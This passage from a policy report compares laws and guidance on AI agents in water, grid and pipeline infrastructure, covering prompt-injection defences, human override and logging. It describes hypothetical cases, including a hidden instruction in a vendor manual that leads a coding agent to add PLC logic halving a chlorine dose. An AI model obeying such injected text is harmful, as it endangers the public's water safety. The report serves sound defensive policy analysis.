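| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state |
| 15 | Provider | The system is suitably accurate and robust, and resists outsiders' attempts to manipulate it |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent people with enough authority oversee the system, and the deployer monitors it and keeps its logs for at least six months |

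Of these texts, Article 14 comes closest to a legal definition of override. Overseers must be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe state matters for chlorine dosing, because stopping the agent does not undo its last setpoint. The Act also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't require prior approval for infrastructure, so a provider can choose a form of oversight that suits the speed of the process. But it also sets no response time, so a stop button that takes a person five minutes to reach could satisfy the wording and still be too late to prevent damage to a boiler.

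Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model go wrong. It does not mention prompt injection, but a ticket with a hidden instruction fits the second description well. The duty is to use reasonable defences, and as with similar duties, it is hard to judge what is reasonable. A false ticket that contains no instruction is harder to fit under either description, because the agent is working as intended on bad information.

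Article 12 similarly leaves open what the logs must contain. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A provider could arguably comply with a log that records each setpoint change but not the ticket that prompted it.

Unlike Montana's law, the Act has substantial penalties. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000. Providers must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it.

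The duties for this group of systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. An agent already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a later deadline. A utility that installed a dosing agent in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore avoid the duties for years. But vendors often replace models, so whether a new model counts as a significant design change could become important.

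It is also uncertain whether the chlorine agent is a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, which fits an agent that sets the dose. But an explanatory passage at the start of the Act describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it but aren't needed for it to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in computing centres. An agent that runs ordinary dosing seems more like part of the process than a protection added to it. On that narrower reading, the agent would not be high-risk, although an AI that monitors for low chlorine would be.

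### US federal policy

The US government has preferred cooperation with AI companies to regulation. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, the law firm Lathrop GPM's summary of a June 2026 order, notes that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. When the administration announced a further order and an agreement with industry on 29 September, the vice president again praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

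The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns AI and cybersecurity but places no duties on operators that use agents. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

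The June order mainly offers utilities help. In it, the White House told CISA to make security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A new clearing house, in which operators take part voluntarily, is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. These measures could help a utility defend against attackers who use AI, but they do little about an attacker who plants malicious text for the utility's own agent to read. The order also provides for binding CISA directives, but these are to protect the federal government's civilian systems.

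The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order signed on 26 August, does impose binding rules on infrastructure, but for a different reason. It lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign-made grid equipment that involve suppliers linked to certain foreign governments and pose a serious risk. The equipment covered includes PLCs, protective relays and safety instrumented systems, and officials may also consider the software and remote access that come with them. The secretary can also order a company to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already in use, after considering the effects on reliability and safety.

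Whether the order applies does not depend on how an AI agent behaves. If a grid company bought a foreign-made controller with a built-in agent, the order could apply because of where the product came from, but it would not cover a badly protected agent from an American vendor. It also excludes local electricity distribution and does not cover water. The order is still relevant to Ewbank's claim that the government can act under existing authority, because the president used it to impose technical conditions on private infrastructure without a new act of Congress. But it relies on emergency powers over foreign threats, which would be a weak basis for a general rule on American companies' agents.

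The other federal question is whether states may act instead. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to Lawfare, it instructs the attorney general to create a task force that would challenge such laws in court. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that the order also calls on the administration and Congress to work on a framework that would forbid conflicting state laws. It adds that the White House had recently suffered a significant defeat in Congress on the issue.

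An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can do so by statute, federal agencies sometimes can under powers Congress has given them, and courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws, so a state can still require operators to protect their agents against prompt injection and let humans override them, though it might be sued.

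The risk would depend on how the law is designed. The December order calls for a congressional ban that would exempt state governments' own purchase and use of AI, so a bill like SB 833, which covered only state agencies, would probably be safe. The exemption would not cover a law for private utilities. Montana's act is an unlikely target, since it requires little of anyone and restricts regulators.

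### The texts compared

The table compares what each text requires or recommends for an agent that controls equipment. For SB 833 it uses the last version.

| Text | Who is covered | Prompt injection | Human override | Records | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 principles | Operators with AI in OT | Named as a risk, with general security measures | Person in the loop, return to conventional or manual control | Inventory, log of inputs and outputs | No |
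| May 2026 guidance | Developers, vendors and users of agents, mainly in IT | Filters, input checks, minimum permissions | Prior approval of high-impact actions, interruption, reversal | Detailed logs of prompts, tool calls and decisions | No |
| Montana's act | Anyone using critical AI to control a critical facility | Nothing | Nothing | A risk management policy | Yes, without a penalty |
| SB 833 | State agencies | Nothing | Live monitoring and prior approval, with an exception | Yearly assessment | No, never passed |
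| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Appropriate measures against manipulated inputs | Ability to disregard, reverse and stop safely | Automatic logs, kept for six months | Yes, with main duties postponed to December 2027 at the latest |
| US executive orders of June and August 2026 | Federal agencies, AI developers, buyers of grid equipment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific to agents | Partly, but not on these subjects |

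### Three cases at the edge of the definitions

A mandate's definitions determine which systems it covers. An agent that writes setpoints is easy to classify, but the existing wording fails in three harder cases.

The first is a language model that reads the utility's tickets each morning and recommends a chlorine setpoint. For a year, staff have entered every setpoint it recommends. The second is a coding agent that writes the program for the dosing pump's PLC. An engineer loads the program, after which the agent has no connection to the plant. The third is a conventional protective relay at an electricity substation, which opens a circuit breaker whenever the current exceeds a fixed limit.

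A sensible law would cover the adviser and the coding agent, because hidden text could affect the equipment through either. It would exclude the relay, which measures electric current and cannot process written instructions.

| Text | Adviser | Coding agent | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 principles | Covered | Covered | Optional |
| May 2026 guidance | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |
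| Montana's act | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| SB 833, for a state agency | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered if it is a safety component | Probably not covered | Not covered |

**The adviser.** Montana's act applies to AI that is a substantial factor in making a "consequential decision", a term it leaves undefined. The adviser seems to meet this test, but the act excludes technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or make recommendations, provided that an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content. Commercial language models usually come with such a policy. The exclusion probably makes sense for an office chatbot, but it would also exempt an adviser that in effect sets the chlorine level for a whole town.

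SB 833 would probably have covered the adviser if a state agency used it, but the agency would have complied without changing anything. Staff enter each setpoint themselves, so a person has technically reviewed and approved every action, even if nobody has ever questioned a recommendation.

The EU's approach is better here. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it does not materially influence decisions, but a system whose recommendations staff always follow plainly does influence them. The approach's weakness is that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. If a vendor sells software as a general maintenance assistant and a utility uses it as a safety component, the Act can treat the utility as the provider, with all the design duties. A small utility might not realise that this has happened.

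A legislator could base the test on how often staff reject bad recommendations that the operator plants among the real ones. If staff reject most of them, the software is only advising, but if they accept most of them, it is effectively in control and the law should treat it as if it had write access. Counting ordinary acceptances would not work, because staff should accept nearly all the recommendations of very good software.

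Suppose a vendor's manual contains a hidden instruction, and the coding agent follows it by adding a line to the plant's control program that halves the chlorine dose whenever the tank is nearly full. The engineer misses the line, as reviewers often do, and loads the program. Weeks later the tank fills and the dose falls. By then there is no agent to disconnect, and a log of the agent's actions at the plant would be empty because the agent never acted there.

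Most of the texts impose duties that apply when an AI system is running or controlling something. In this example, an AI wrote the program a month ago, and an ordinary PLC now runs it. Montana's act applies to facilities that critical AI controls "in whole or in part", which is hard to apply to a plant where the AI only wrote the program. SB 833 covered AI used to operate or manage infrastructure. A court might have accepted that managing a plant includes writing its control programs, but the bill didn't make this clear. Under the EU's act, a general coding tool is not a safety component merely because one customer uses it to program a pump.

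The December principles come closest to dealing with this. For AI that actively updates control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. A binding version could apply to any program or limit that an AI system has written for OT equipment, for as long as the equipment uses it. The operator would have to test the program before loading it, record which agent wrote it and from what documents, and keep the last version known to work. Staff would then override the AI by restoring that version. A separate device that enforces the minimum dose would protect the water even if the test missed the malicious line.

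A law that defines AI too broadly could endanger equipment that relays protect. The agencies' December principles count some software without machine learning as AI, including the simple "ladder logic" that many PLCs run and a class of safety instrumented systems. The principles focus on machine learning and language models but add that operators may apply the guidance to other automation. Operators can ignore that suggestion when it makes no sense, but they would have to follow a law that combined the same definition with SB 833's rule that a person must approve every action. A relay has to react to a fault within a fraction of a second, and the equipment could burn out while the relay waited for approval.

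Montana avoids this by covering only systems based on machine learning. The EU's definition requires a system to "infer" how to produce its output, and the Act's explanatory text excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. That exclusion is hard to apply when a coding agent has written the rules. The relay would behave as before and probably still would not count as AI, because it infers nothing, but its rules would no longer come solely from people.

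SB 833's definition also relied on the word "infer", and its list of excluded software named spam filters, firewalls and calculators but not protective relays. If a relay had met the definition, the bill's exception would have allowed periodic review for it, so the practical harm would have been small. Directly excluding protective equipment would be clearer.

A harder case is already plausible, because CISA and its partners say one use of small models inside controllers is to keep a process in a known safe state. A relay with such a model uses machine learning and influences physical equipment, so it would meet the basic definition of AI in Montana, the EU and SB 833. But it still cannot read text and has to act before a person could approve anything.

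A single definition of AI therefore cannot set the scope of every duty. The duty to defend against prompt injection fits systems that take in content outsiders can influence, such as text, wherever those systems sit on the network. The override duty fits any learned system that can change a process, including reinforcement-learning products such as RLTune, except for protective functions that have to act faster than people can. The operator of the relay with a model inside could instead keep a conventional relay beside it, set to trip at a fixed current regardless of the model's output.

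## What earlier infrastructure security mandates achieved

Governments have imposed binding cybersecurity rules on parts of infrastructure since 2008, most of them written without AI in mind. These rules have changed what operators do, but hardly anyone has measured whether they made attacks rarer or less harmful. Regulators usually report compliance figures instead, such as how many companies passed an audit. A company can pass an audit and still be easy to attack, so compliance is weak evidence of security.

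Past rules also show how such efforts fail. The EPA's rule for US water utilities lasted only months, and most EU countries missed the deadline for NIS2, the EU's main law on infrastructure cybersecurity.

### The North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary body after a large blackout in 1965. A 2005 law let it write enforceable standards for the high-voltage grid, and its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards became mandatory in 2008. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and can order NERC to write new ones. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) counts 14 CIP standards. Among other things, companies must identify their critical computer systems, train staff, restrict network access, install security patches, record changes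 and plan for incidents.

NERC expects companies to report their own violations, and it also uses audits and spot checks. In January 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a company it did not name. Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019), a law firm's summary, lists alleged failures including an inaccurate inventory of critical systems, changes made without following the company's own procedures, and missed annual training. NERC can also treat a large number of minor violations as a serious risk, and it can penalise a company before any attack occurs. A rule on prompt injection would have to allow this too, since there is no confirmed physical incident to punish.

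Most companies seem to comply with the CIP standards. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) summarises a year of FERC audits, which found that most of the companies' procedures met the standards but that some potential violations remained.

The evidence on security is mostly opinion. Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had implemented, audited or helped write the CIP standards. The participants considered the standards important for security, but described unclear requirements, heavy paperwork, inconsistent auditors and rules that lag behind current needs. The study was designed to find problems, so it does not show how those problems compare with the benefits. Sahin and colleagues also review earlier research, which credits CIP with giving utilities a baseline of security and more awareness of the risks, but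 also found companies treating it as a box-ticking exercise. Ladendorff (2014), in *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability*, also relied on security professionals' opinions, and warned that a compliant company may still be unable to withstand an attack.

Incident counts are not much more informative. NERC widened its reporting standard because the old one may have missed real threats, but its *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* reports no material change in the number of incidents or attempts that companies reported afterwards. In 2024 companies reported three, none of which affected grid reliability (Poskanzer, 2025). The low numbers could mean that the grid is well defended, or that companies fail to notice attacks or interpret the reporting definition narrowly. NERC began its study partly to find out how companies were interpreting the definition.

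### AI agents under the CIP standards

The CIP requirements depend on how much harm a system could do to the grid. A power plant's control system is "medium impact", for example, if it could affect 1,500 megawatts of generation within 15 minutes. Some large plants have divided their controls so that no single system reaches the threshold. This saves paperwork and also limits what an intruder can do from one system. An AI agent with write access to every unit would undo that separation, and would probably count as medium impact itself.

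| Agent | Likely treatment under CIP |
|---|---|
| Writes settings at a major grid control centre | The full requirements |
| Writes settings at one small generator | Lighter "low-impact" requirements |
| Advises engineers from the office network | Rules on access to sensitive grid information, if it can read any |
| Writes settings on a local distribution network | Usually not covered |

The second and fourth rows are serious gaps. In a January review of its standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the OT used to run the grid now falls outside the medium and high categories, as smaller sites and outside operators do more of the work. An attacker could combine many small compromises into a large one, for example by exploiting a flaw in an agent that hundreds of small generators had bought from the same vendor. A rule based on assessing each site separately would not account for this danger.

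SANS's *Ukrainian Grid Attack* matches the events of the 2015 blackout to CIP requirements that might have helped, but notes that CIP would not have covered most similar local distribution facilities in the United States.

Even where CIP applies in full, it does not specifically require defending an agent against injected text or letting people override the agent. Almost all of the standards predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it, as an Energy Central post points out. The access rules would let an agent reach fewer systems, but they mainly concern whether an account has permission, and a hijacked agent uses an account that already has permission.

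Auditors have started to ask about AI under the existing standards. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, FERC's staff report on its 2026 audits raised the issue of AI tools' access under CIP-004, which governs who may use critical systems and information about them. Ampyx's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes a related problem. Companies must keep a baseline of the software on each critical system and record any change to it. If a vendor updates a model on its own servers, an agent that uses it may behave differently while the baseline stays the same. The update could make the agent easier to hijack, and nobody at the utility would have reviewed it. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the baseline to include the model's version.

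A new CIP standard for agents would take much longer. NERC began adapting its standards to virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones, in 2016, and the FERC rule approving the changes took effect in May 2026. At that pace, a standard started today would be approved in 2036.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 criminals used ransomware to lock computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. They got in through a remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport screening, had relied on voluntary guidelines.

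Within weeks, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025), TSA ordered the most important pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA, appoint a coordinator reachable at any hour, and look for gaps in their security. A second directive, in July 2021, required specific measures.

TSA rewrote the second directive in 2022 to focus on outcomes. Each company now proposes its own measures in a plan that TSA must approve. Companies must also keep an incident response plan and regularly assess whether their measures work. The freedom to choose measures suits OT. For example, a fixed patching deadline could force a company to restart a controller in the middle of a delivery, whereas a rule about outcomes would let it isolate the controller until the next maintenance shutdown. A water utility could likewise enforce a minimum chlorine setpoint in the PLC or in a separate device,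 as long as the agent could not bypass it.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge every plan. TSA estimates that about 100 companies respond to these requirements each year and spend a total of 80,231 hours on the paperwork, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. That is about 800 hours per company, or two-fifths of a full-time job, not including the cost of any equipment. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so the EPA would need far more staff to review individual plans in the same way. It could instead publish standard limits for common types of plant and review only the exceptions.

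DHS asserts that focusing on outcomes improves security, but its notice includes no measurements. There is still some reason to expect a benefit, because the directives require companies to control access to their systems, and the attackers got into Colonial through weak access control. A few years without a similar shutdown would be weak evidence that the directives work, since such shutdowns were already rare.

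The pipeline directives probably reach AI agents better than any other US rule described here. They cover IT and OT systems whose compromise could disrupt operations, which would include an agent that can change a pump's speed. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), the version that took effect in May 2025 requires companies to identify these systems, divide up their networks, control access and monitor continuously. None of these requirements is specific to prompt injection, but TSA could refuse to approve a plan that ignored the agent without having to write a new rule. It could also ask the company to show that its response plan works with the agent disconnected.

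### The EPA's attempt to inspect water utilities

In a March 2023 memorandum, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, the inspections that water systems undergo every three to five years. If a utility used operational technology (OT), the state had to evaluate how well the OT was protected, and the utility had to correct any significant deficiency. The EPA argued that it was only interpreting existing rules on inspecting a water system's equipment and operation.

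Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water utility associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the public consultation that a new rule requires, and had exceeded its powers under the Safe Drinking Water Act. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never decided whether the EPA could have imposed the same duty through a proper rule.

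The memorandum was in force for about four months, too short a time to affect security or to show what it would cost. It is more useful as evidence about which legal method to choose. If the EPA used a memorandum to require protections for AI agents, it would invite the same kind of lawsuit. A formal rule would take years but have a better chance of surviving in court.

A 2018 law still requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including their computers, and to certify to the EPA that they have done so. In May 2024 the EPA reported that over 70% of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of that law. This figure measures only compliance, and the inspected utilities may not be typical. But it suggests that many utilities neglect even simple paperwork when nobody checks.

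The 2023 memorandum would have covered the chlorine agent that writes setpoints, because that agent is part of the utility's OT. The 2018 law covers it only as one of the risks a utility must assess. However, drinking-water law already regulates the result of the agent's dosing. A utility that draws on rivers or lakes may not let the disinfectant in the water leaving its plant stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. If a hijacked agent caused that, the utility would have broken the law regardless of what it had documented about AI. The rule is easy to check, but a utility breaks it only after under-treated water has left the plant, whereas a limit on the agent's setpoint would act earlier.

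### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, adopted in 2022, covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and water. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and be able to keep operating during an incident. They must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

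Unlike the AI Act, a directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to pass. The next month, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not fully doing so, and in May 2025 it sent 19 a further warning. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, more than a year late. Companies in late countries had to prepare for duties without knowing the details, and those operating in several countries faced different rules in each.

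Before the NIS2 directive passed, the European Commission forecast that newly covered organisations would need to raise IT security spending by up to 22% in the first few years, and those already under the previous directive by up to 12%. Higher spending may not improve security, and it is too early to know whether NIS2 has reduced successful attacks.

NIS2 covers AI agents because it applies to the computer systems an organisation uses to provide its services. Most small utilities are exempt, but a larger European water utility already has a general duty to secure any AI agent it uses for dosing, even though the EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for infrastructure. The directive doesn't mention prompt injection or human override, so a national regulator would have to decide whether adequate risk management includes prompt injection defences and human override.

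### Measuring the effect on security

The Idaho National Laboratory article *The effect of the NERC CIP standards* asks whether data "or only speculation" support the assumption that the standards made the grid more secure. The question is hard to answer because serious attacks are rare, companies keep them confidential, and regulated companies tend to be larger than unregulated ones.

Researchers have measured the effect of a security law more convincingly outside infrastructure. In 2011 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that US state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. They could estimate this because states passed their laws in different years and identity theft is common enough to count. Delays to NIS2 have made a similar study possible, because otherwise comparable companies came under the rules at different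 times. But attacks that damage equipment are so rare that the study would need some other measure of security.

To provide that measure, testers could carry out authorised attacks on power plants just above and just below the 1,500-megawatt threshold and compare how far they got. The comparison would be complicated because companies that divided their control systems have partly chosen which side of the threshold they are on, but it would still be better evidence than an audit score.

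For AI agents, a regulator could collect good evidence cheaply if it started before the mandate took effect. Inspectors could send forbidden commands from agents' accounts at a sample of utilities and count how many the plants accept. Repeating the test a year after the rules took effect, at covered and exempt utilities, would show whether the rules had reduced what a hijacked agent can do. The test would measure changes in the plants rather than in their documents, but it would not show how many attacks the rules prevented.

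### Who could impose the duties in the United States

Ewbank's claim in HSToday that her proposals are possible "within existing policy authority" is partly true of DHS and mostly false of CISA.

DHS can issue cybersecurity directives, which CISA administers, that bind federal civilian agencies but not private power companies or city water utilities. CISA regulated security, including cybersecurity, at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants until July 2023, when Congress let the programme's legal authority expire. CISA can demand certain information, for example to identify the owner of a vulnerable device, but it has no general power to tell operators how to configure their systems.

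CISA's main new power comes from a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require covered operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which was still under White House review on 10 November 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). TSA's directives have required major pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA since 2021, although Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to. The new rule could give the government better data on hijacked agents, but it would not require operators to protect their agents from hijacking.

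Other parts of DHS have stronger powers. TSA can regulate pipelines, railways and aviation. The Coast Guard can regulate ports and ships, and issued a cybersecurity rule in 2025. The remaining sectors mostly have regulators outside DHS.

| Sector | Who can bind operators | Could they require protection of AI agents without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines, railways, aviation | TSA | Probably, through new directives or the approval of security plans |
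| Ports and ships | Coast Guard | Probably, by amending its 2025 rule |
| High-voltage grid | NERC and FERC | Yes, but a new standard could take years |
| Nuclear plants | NRC | Probably, since it already regulates their cybersecurity |
| Local electricity distribution | Mostly state regulators | Depends on the state |
| Drinking water | EPA and the states | Uncertain after the 2023 lawsuit |

TSA's emergency power is the fastest of these. TSA can issue a directive without public consultation if its administrator determines that transport security requires it immediately. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it, as it did with the pipeline directives. The Colonial attack was an obvious emergency. Without a confirmed case of prompt injection disrupting a physical process, TSA would find it harder to justify skipping consultation for a rule on AI agents,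 though it could cite the experiments.

Agencies also have less room to interpret old laws broadly than they did in 2023. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation. An agency that read a duty to restrict AI agents into a 1970s law would therefore take a greater legal risk.

Congress would have to act before CISA could set minimum requirements across all 16 sectors, and probably before anyone could do so reliably for water. One model is a House bill introduced in 2024 with support from the American Water Works Association. It would have created an equivalent of NERC for water, with industry experts drafting standards and the EPA approving them, but it did not pass. More recently, two senior senators responded to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telephone companies, with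 a bill to have government and industry write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). If a real attack on that scale led them to propose only voluntary measures, a binding law against a mostly experimental threat may be difficult to pass.

### CISA in late 2026

CISA would have trouble using any new enforcement powers. It has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The White House has proposed a 2027 budget for the agency of about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. In August 2026 CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six types of free security assessment, which it described as redundant. Small water utilities may miss them most. One researcher told McKay that many have about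 12 employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time.

CISA is hiring again. Its acting director says about 400 candidates are going through hiring or security clearance and at least 600 more hires will follow, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). But *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency is looking for people with broad knowledge of infrastructure rather than specialists in one sector. Generalists can advise many kinds of operator, though they may be unable to judge a plant's dosing limit.

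CISA's leaders have not asked for a regulator's role either. Jen Easterly, who ran the agency until January 2025, often said it had no intention of becoming a regulator. Michael LoSapio, the current nominee, told senators in November that its "sole purpose" is to give defenders resources and information, according to Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. Senators from both parties oppose his nomination. The White House has assigned a new AI task force to coordinate with infrastructure operators and has left CISA out of its public discussions of the group, as Geller reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

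CISA could still make a mandate cheaper for others to enforce, for example by publishing a standard forbidden-command test that TSA, NERC and state water inspectors could adapt to the equipment they know.

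## Arguments for and against making the duties compulsory

The case for legally binding rules on AI agents in infrastructure has five premises:

1. AI agents will hold authority over equipment that can hurt people when it goes wrong.
2. Nobody can rule out prompt injection in an agent that reads outsiders' text.
3. Known measures reduce the harm that a hijacked or mistaken agent can do.
4. Operators will spend too little on those measures if left to themselves, because other people bear much of the loss.
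5. Regulators can check compliance at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs the fourth premise as well as the first three, because an operator that bore all the harm from a bad dose would have every reason to prevent one without a law. It needs the fifth because a rule that nobody can check mostly produces paperwork. The premises support some duties better than others. For example, evidence that people approve dangerous commands weakens the case for requiring prior approval, but does not affect the case for requiring limits on what an agent's account can do.

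### Who wants binding rules

Ewbank and Senator Jerry McNerney are among the few people who have called for binding rules on AI in infrastructure specifically. *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, published by the senator's office, presents SB 833 as common sense and, if enacted, the first law of its kind in the country. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the campaign group Oakland Privacy supported the bill and argued that an accident would cost far more than the oversight, but the group gave no figures.

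Many more groups want binding cybersecurity rules for the water sector in general, especially since the summer of 2026. The American Water Works Association joined the 2023 lawsuit against the EPA's inspection memorandum, but AWWA (2026) advocates nationwide minimum requirements, provided that water professionals help write them and they suit utilities of different sizes. Westerling reports in *Minnesota Water System Attacks Prompt NAWC Call For Stronger Cybersecurity Standards* that private water companies called for stronger standards after attacks on more than 30 community systems in Minnesota. These companies may also have a commercial interest, since costly standards give small public systems a reason to sell to larger companies.

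Scott Dewhirst is deputy general manager of engineering and technology at Fairfax Water, a large public utility in Virginia. Speaking for the largest public systems, he told a Senate committee that some federal minimum would help, provided the government paid for it and the rules were not too prescriptive (Dewhirst, 2026, *Testimony of Scott Dewhirst*). The security researcher Josh Corman told a House committee that government is an important part of the answer, but not the only part (Corman, 2026).

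Opposition remains strong in Congress. *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that two Senate Democrats introduced a bill in August to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities. Republicans and industry have long fought such standards. *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late* (TechRadar, 2026) apparently describes the same bill, which it says would give the EPA more money and tools for assessing utilities. States may move sooner. Illinois lawmakers were working on their own bill in September, according to *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities* (Shea, 2026). State utility regulators passed a cybersecurity resolution at their annual meeting, and Powelson addressed it on behalf of private water companies in *NAWC Statement On Passage Of A Comprehensive Cybersecurity Resolution*.

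The water groups are asking for basic cybersecurity, not rules on AI agents, so a legislator should not count them as supporters of Ewbank's proposal. But their conditions about money and flexibility would also apply to it.

### How soon agents will control equipment

Water utilities have strong reasons to give agents more to do. Andy Bochman, who advises utilities at the consultancy West Yost and used to work on grid security at Idaho National Laboratory, writes in *AI Guardrails #2* that many organisations expect 30% to 40% of their staff to retire within a few years. He adds that vendors offer energy savings of 20% to 30% from better pump schedules. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (Dragos, 2026), Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, also sees a race towards AI in infrastructure.

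One objection to making the duties compulsory is that few agents control anything yet. Rob Demain, head of the security provider e2e-assure, calls the adoption of AI in industry and infrastructure "limited" in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*. Bochman (2026), in *AI Guardrails #4*, thinks that only the best-resourced water utilities should experiment with agents in or near operations and that the other 99% should wait.

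Attackers are getting in by simpler routes than prompt injection. According to AWWA, the attacks of summer 2026 hit utilities in at least seven states and targeted control equipment connected to the internet. Dewhirst cites research from 2024 in which more than half of the exposed water and wastewater devices accepted commands without a password.

The rarity of agents that can change a process is a weak argument against the duties, because it lowers their cost as well as their benefit. A utility with no such agents would spend almost nothing to comply. Adding a dosing limit is also cheaper before staff come to depend on the agent than afterwards. And a utility may acquire an agent without really deciding to. Bochman warns that AI is arriving in new versions of the SCADA and maintenance software that utilities already use, even at some utilities that have tried to ban it.

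But rarity is a good reason to address other risks first. An inspector with one day at a small water plant should look for controllers exposed to the internet before asking about AI. If Congress will pass only one water-security bill, that bill should deal with the exposed controllers first.

### Whether prompt injection is the right target

The second premise is the best supported of the five. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI and Google all treat prompt injection as a lasting problem. Although newer models resist it far better than older ones, the problem seems unlikely to disappear by the time a law arrives, because attackers' models are improving too and utilities tend to keep software for many years.

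Bochman thinks the main danger of generative AI in a water plant is that it can do harm while working as instructed, with no attacker involved. In one of his scenarios, an AI system reschedules a utility's pumps and saves $2 million of electricity in a year, but the new schedule causes small pressure surges, each within the normal range, which slowly weaken the pipe joints. In the second year a main breaks and the flood does $100 million of damage.

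The scenario is invented, but it shows two ways a law could fail. A duty to defend against prompt injection would not apply, because nobody injected a prompt. A fixed pressure limit would not help, because no single surge exceeded it. The utility would have needed a limit on the number of surges, and an engineer would first have had to realise that the number mattered.

So the second premise is true, but it supports a wider duty than the one Ewbank names. A rule that limits what an agent can do to the process also covers invented facts, gradual loss of accuracy and false tickets that contain no instruction. It does not cover slow damage that nobody foresaw, for which the remedy is ordinary pipe inspection.

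### Whether the measures work

Known measures differ greatly in quality. The evidence that they work is good for fixed limits outside the model, fair for recent models that resist injection, and poor for both filters that face a determined attacker and human approval of one routine proposal after another.

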